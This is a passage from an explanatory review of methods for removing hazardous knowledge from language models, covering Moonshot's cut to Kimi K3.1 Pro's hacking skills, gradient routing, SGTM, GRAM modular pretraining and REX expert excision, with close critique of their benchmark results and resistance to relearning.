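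According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot found that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, because its general data included security material and its reinforcement learning included security tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

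Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal, using its own test of exploiting real flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, security data removed (released) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

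The new training raised the score by 57 points with the security data and by 48 without it, so removing that data prevented only about a sixth of the gain. Most of the skills a model needs to exploit a flaw, such as reading unfamiliar code and testing ideas about it, are also part of ordinary programming. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered from the start, so Moonshot's model kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned in pretraining.

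The released model is still very capable. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached this level before. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on the kind of security tasks Moonshot left out.

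### Gradient routing and unlabelled text

Cloud and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The developer keeps the harmful text in the training data but reserves some of the model's parameters for it. For each training example *x*, a mask decides which weights can change:

change in weight *j* = −η × *m*ⱼ(*x*) × gradient for weight *j*

As before, η is the step size. A mask value *m*ⱼ of 1 lets the example change the weight, and 0 prevents it. In the simplest version, a document labelled as virology has a mask of 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all others. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights, which should also remove what the model learned from those documents.

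No developer will label every harmful document, though. Cloud and colleagues found that much of what a model learns from the unlabelled ones still collects in the reserved part, even though those documents can update any weight. They call this effect absorption.

The way gradients work suggests two reasons for absorption. Labelled virology text has already trained some reserved neurons to respond to virology, so they also become active on unlabelled virology text. The change to a weight is proportional to its input, so the weights these neurons feed into change more than those fed by inactive neurons. The reserved part also already helps to predict the text, which reduces the error that drives changes to the other weights. If this account is right, absorption should work only for unlabelled text that resembles the labelled examples, so it would miss kinds of harmful knowledge that the developer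 never thought to label.

Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking, or SGTM, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, let labelled biology text update only the reserved parameters, and then removed those parameters. When some labels were wrong, SGTM gave a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than data filtering did.

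They also retrained the cut-down model on biology. It needed 92 million tokens to match a model that had learned biology normally, while a model edited with RMU needed 13 million. The sevenfold difference is large, but RMU is easy to beat on this kind of test. The model is also tiny by current standards, and predicting encyclopaedia articles about biology is very different from helping someone culture a pathogen.

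### One training run, several models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, turned the same idea into a way of serving different versions of one model to different users. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small extra MLP to every layer for each sensitive subject. The layer's MLP output becomes

output = *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*)

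Here *h* is the input, *E*₁ is the core MLP, which always runs, and the other *E*s are the extra modules. Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no router. The data labels determine which module runs during training, and the operator chooses which modules run during use. A hospital could have the virology module on and the cybersecurity module off, while the public version would have neither.

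During training, each batch of virology text runs through the core MLP and the virology module. The module updates on every such batch, but the rest of the model updates on only some of them, about half in the main experiment. Updating the rest of the model less often would isolate virology better but make the full model worse at it. On some batches of general text, GRAM also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work both with and without the modules.

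The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, alongside 16 billion tokens of general text. Roland and colleagues measured what each version knew by how well it predicted text on the subject:

compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well ÷ all its training steps

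The ordinary model trains on all the data. A version with a ratio of 0.6 on virology predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. GRAM's results were close to those of separately filtered models on general text, the subjects it kept and the subjects it removed. GRAM needed one training run instead of the five needed for the five filtered models.

It also resisted relearning about as well as filtering did when the experimenters fine-tuned it on text from a removed subject. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions as uncertain as possible on the text it is meant to forget.

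A simpler method did about as well as GRAM on most measures. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were turned on at once, because the adapters interfered with each other.

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when half the training data had no labels. On subjects the models weren't supposed to know, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Those two methods have to treat unlabelled virology as general text, so the shared weights learn it. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains the difference but say they haven't investigated this directly. The test was also easier than real conditions would be, because when labels are missing at random, the labelled half resembles the rest, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss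 unusual documents.

### Does isolation improve with size?

Roland and colleagues repeated the test on seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell for both GRAM and filtering as the models grew, and the models also became harder to retrain. They ran the two largest sizes only once each.

The falling ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models still have more knowledge of the removed subject. In an invented example, a small ordinary model has a loss of 3.0 on virology text (lower is better), and its cut-down version has a loss of 3.2. A large ordinary model has a loss of 2.4, and its cut-down version has a loss of 2.8. Removal raised the large model's loss by twice as much, but its cut-down version still predicts virology text better than the small ordinary model, which was trained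 on virology. If a given level of knowledge is dangerous, a large enough model might reach it from general text alone.

The retraining was also mild. Roland and colleagues used 512 passages, or about half a million tokens, at every model size, while O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million tokens. Using the same amount at every size partly explains why larger models seemed harder to retrain, because it was a smaller fraction of the data they had learned from. Roland and colleagues describe their test as modelling a limited adversary, and expect even filtered models to recover partly under heavier training.

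They also acknowledge that they measured prediction loss, not whether the models could carry out a task, and that they don't know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation or weaken it. Nobody has shown that GRAM works in a production system, they note, and it would add complexity that developers may not want.

According to Roland and colleagues, concurrent work by Ghosal and colleagues (2026) isolates many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects. The method assigns each fact to its own sparse set of parameters, which a developer can later remove. This suits private or copyrighted facts better than harmful knowledge, which is hard to list. The method does not limit how much the training text for a fact can also change the shared parameters, and the work covers only one model size.

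### REX: moving knowledge within a finished model

Filtering, SGTM and GRAM all have to begin before the model has learned the harmful material. Jin and colleagues designed REX (relocating into removable experts) for mixture-of-experts models that already exist. It has six steps:

1. **Copy experts.** REX counts how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two. An expert that handles 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones has a difference of only 2 points, so REX would rather copy one that handles 9% and 1%. It then weakens the originals, halving their weights in the main biology run.
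2. **Mask gradients.** Hazardous text can update only the copies and the router. General text can update only the original experts and the router, and the copies are off while the model processes it. Attention, embeddings and the shared expert stay frozen.
3. **Steer the router.** Penalties push hazardous text toward the copies and general text away from them.
4. **Excise.** The developer deletes the copies.
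5. **Clean up.** A light round of RMU in a few early layers suppresses hazardous knowledge that remains in the other parameters.
6. **Train the full model and excise again.** The developer puts the copies back, does the usual instruction training, and deletes them once more before public release. Vetted users can have the model with the copies still in place.

In most of the runs, the main penalty on hazardous text in the third step was

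penalty = 6 × max(0, 0.75 − *z*)

where *z* is the share of the router's weight that goes to the copies. At a share of 60%, the penalty is 0.9, and it disappears at 75%. On general text, a similar penalty starts once the share exceeds 2%. After this training, the copies received 65–76% of the weight on hazardous biology text, up from 17–27%. On cybersecurity text, for which there was much less training data, they received 35–47%.

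### What deleting the experts removes

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4. For hazardous biology in Qwen3.5, the scores at each stage before instruction training were:

| Stage | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Copies added, router trained | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU cleanup | 32.4% | 77.2% |
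| Copies put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

Deleting the copies lowered the score by 19 points, and the model could still answer well over half of the questions. The RMU cleanup lowered the score by another 30 points, so most of the apparent removal came from the kind of edit REX is supposed to improve on.

Putting the copies back raised the score by 48 points (last row), which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the knowledge sits in the copies. But the gain may come partly from knowledge elsewhere in the model becoming usable again. There are copies in every layer, including the few where RMU changed the other experts, so with them in place most of the hazardous text bypasses the experts that RMU disrupted. The 19 points lost before the cleanup are a better measure of what the copies hold.

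The copies do hold something specific to biology, though. When Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2, its biology score stayed at about 79%. Deleting the copies lowered it to 64%. The two deletions had about the same effect on MMLU.

"Relocating" may be too strong a word. According to the training settings in the appendix, the copies' weights stayed fixed during the masking stage in four of the six runs, including the one in the table. In those runs, the copies learned nothing from the hazardous text and kept what they had when REX copied them, while the router learned to rely on them and the original experts partly forgot. An ablation on Intern-S2 also suggests that the parts of the method beyond gradient masking add only a little. After the copies were deleted, the biology score was 68.4% with gradient masking alone and 64.3% with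 the full method.

### The comparison with RMU

After further training on 250 million tokens of instruction data, Qwen3.5's biology score was 78.3% with ordinary RMU and 42.8% with REX. Jin and colleagues conclude that only REX kept the knowledge removed after later fine-tuning.

The REX model, however, had its copies in place during the training and lost them only afterwards, while the RMU model was trained as it was. Someone who downloads the public REX model doesn't have the copies, so they can't train it that way.

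Jin and colleagues ran the more relevant test as one of their ablations. They deleted the copies, cleaned up with RMU, and then trained the excised model directly on the same 250 million tokens. The table gives WMDP scores and, for comparison, the lowest score any usable unlearning baseline reached after the same training.

| Model and subject | Excised, before training | Excised, then trained | Trained, then excised | Lowest baseline after training |
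|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4% | 63.0% | 42.8% | 76.0% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% | 75.6% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6% | 55.7% | 41.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 40.6% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3% | 35.9% | 29.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 35.5% |

Training the excised Qwen3.5 directly almost doubled its biology score, to 63.0%. The kept share was 40%, compared with 80% when the copies were in place during training and 13% for RMU. REX leads RMU by 35.5 points in the headline comparison, but 20 of those points come from the order of training and excision. The lead is only about 15 points when both models are trained in their edited form. Under that condition, REX has no advantage over the best baseline on cybersecurity in Gemma 4.

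Those 15 points still matter, and they seem to come from deleting the experts. In Qwen3.5, the biology score was 62.9% after deletion without any cleanup, and the excised model scored 63.0% after further training. In Intern-S2, the figures were 64.3% and 64.6%. Further training seems to have undone the RMU cleanup almost completely in these two models, while the effect of deleting the experts lasted. The match could be partly a coincidence, and the cleanup lasted better in the other four cases. But we would expect such a match if deleting parameters removes some knowledge for good and RMU only suppresses the rest.

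Jin and colleagues think keeping the copies in place helps because the router sends them text related to the hazardous subject. The copies absorb the updates from that text, and removing the copies later removes those updates too. That must have happened to some extent, but the training data contained no life-science subsets, so there can't have been much biology to absorb. The bypass could also explain the benefit. With the copies in place, the full model already answers the biology questions well, so training would do little to repair the experts that RMU disrupted.

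### Which order suits which developer?

The result for training first and excising afterwards is still useful to a developer who does all the instruction training before release. But the natural comparison is instruction training followed by RMU, an order Jin and colleagues didn't include. Before any further training, RMU had lowered the biology scores to 44.1% in Qwen3.5, 37.4% in Intern-S2 and 29.2% in Gemma 4. If it worked equally well after instruction training, the Qwen3.5 score would be close to REX's final 42.8%, and the Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 scores would be well below REX's 55.0% and 41.3%. REX might therefore have no advantage on this test at release. Its advantage would appear once other people began to train the model, and the figures for the excised model are the relevant ones for that situation.

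Even those figures may be optimistic, because Jin and colleagues did all the further training on harmless instructions, whereas the tests of *Deep Ignorance*, SGTM and GRAM used hazardous text. None of their nine baselines was designed to resist relearning either. They mention methods that are, including sharpness-aware minimisation, but didn't run them. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, adding CIR made removal last much better, even though the retraining used hazardous questions. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a method that edits existing weights can do better than the baselines in the table.

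REX also removes a good deal of ordinary biology knowledge. It lowers Qwen3.5's MMLU score by 5.2 points compared with the original model. The abstract's figure of less than three points is for excision alone, measured against the version that still has the copies. More than half of the 5.2-point loss comes from ten biology and health subjects, where the score fell from 86.9% to 66.9%. In Intern-S2, the score on these subjects was 85.8% after the same RMU cleanup without excision and 68.2% after the full method.

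This loss makes the public model less useful to medical students and affects how to interpret the WMDP scores. A model that has lost much of its general biology will do worse on questions about hazardous biology, and further training on data without life sciences won't restore that knowledge. Some of REX's durability may therefore come from removing a broader subject than RMU does. Filtering could have the same effect if the filter were broad enough. A biology student who fine-tuned the excised model on textbooks would restore some of the ordinary knowledge, and perhaps some of the hazardous knowledge that depends on it.
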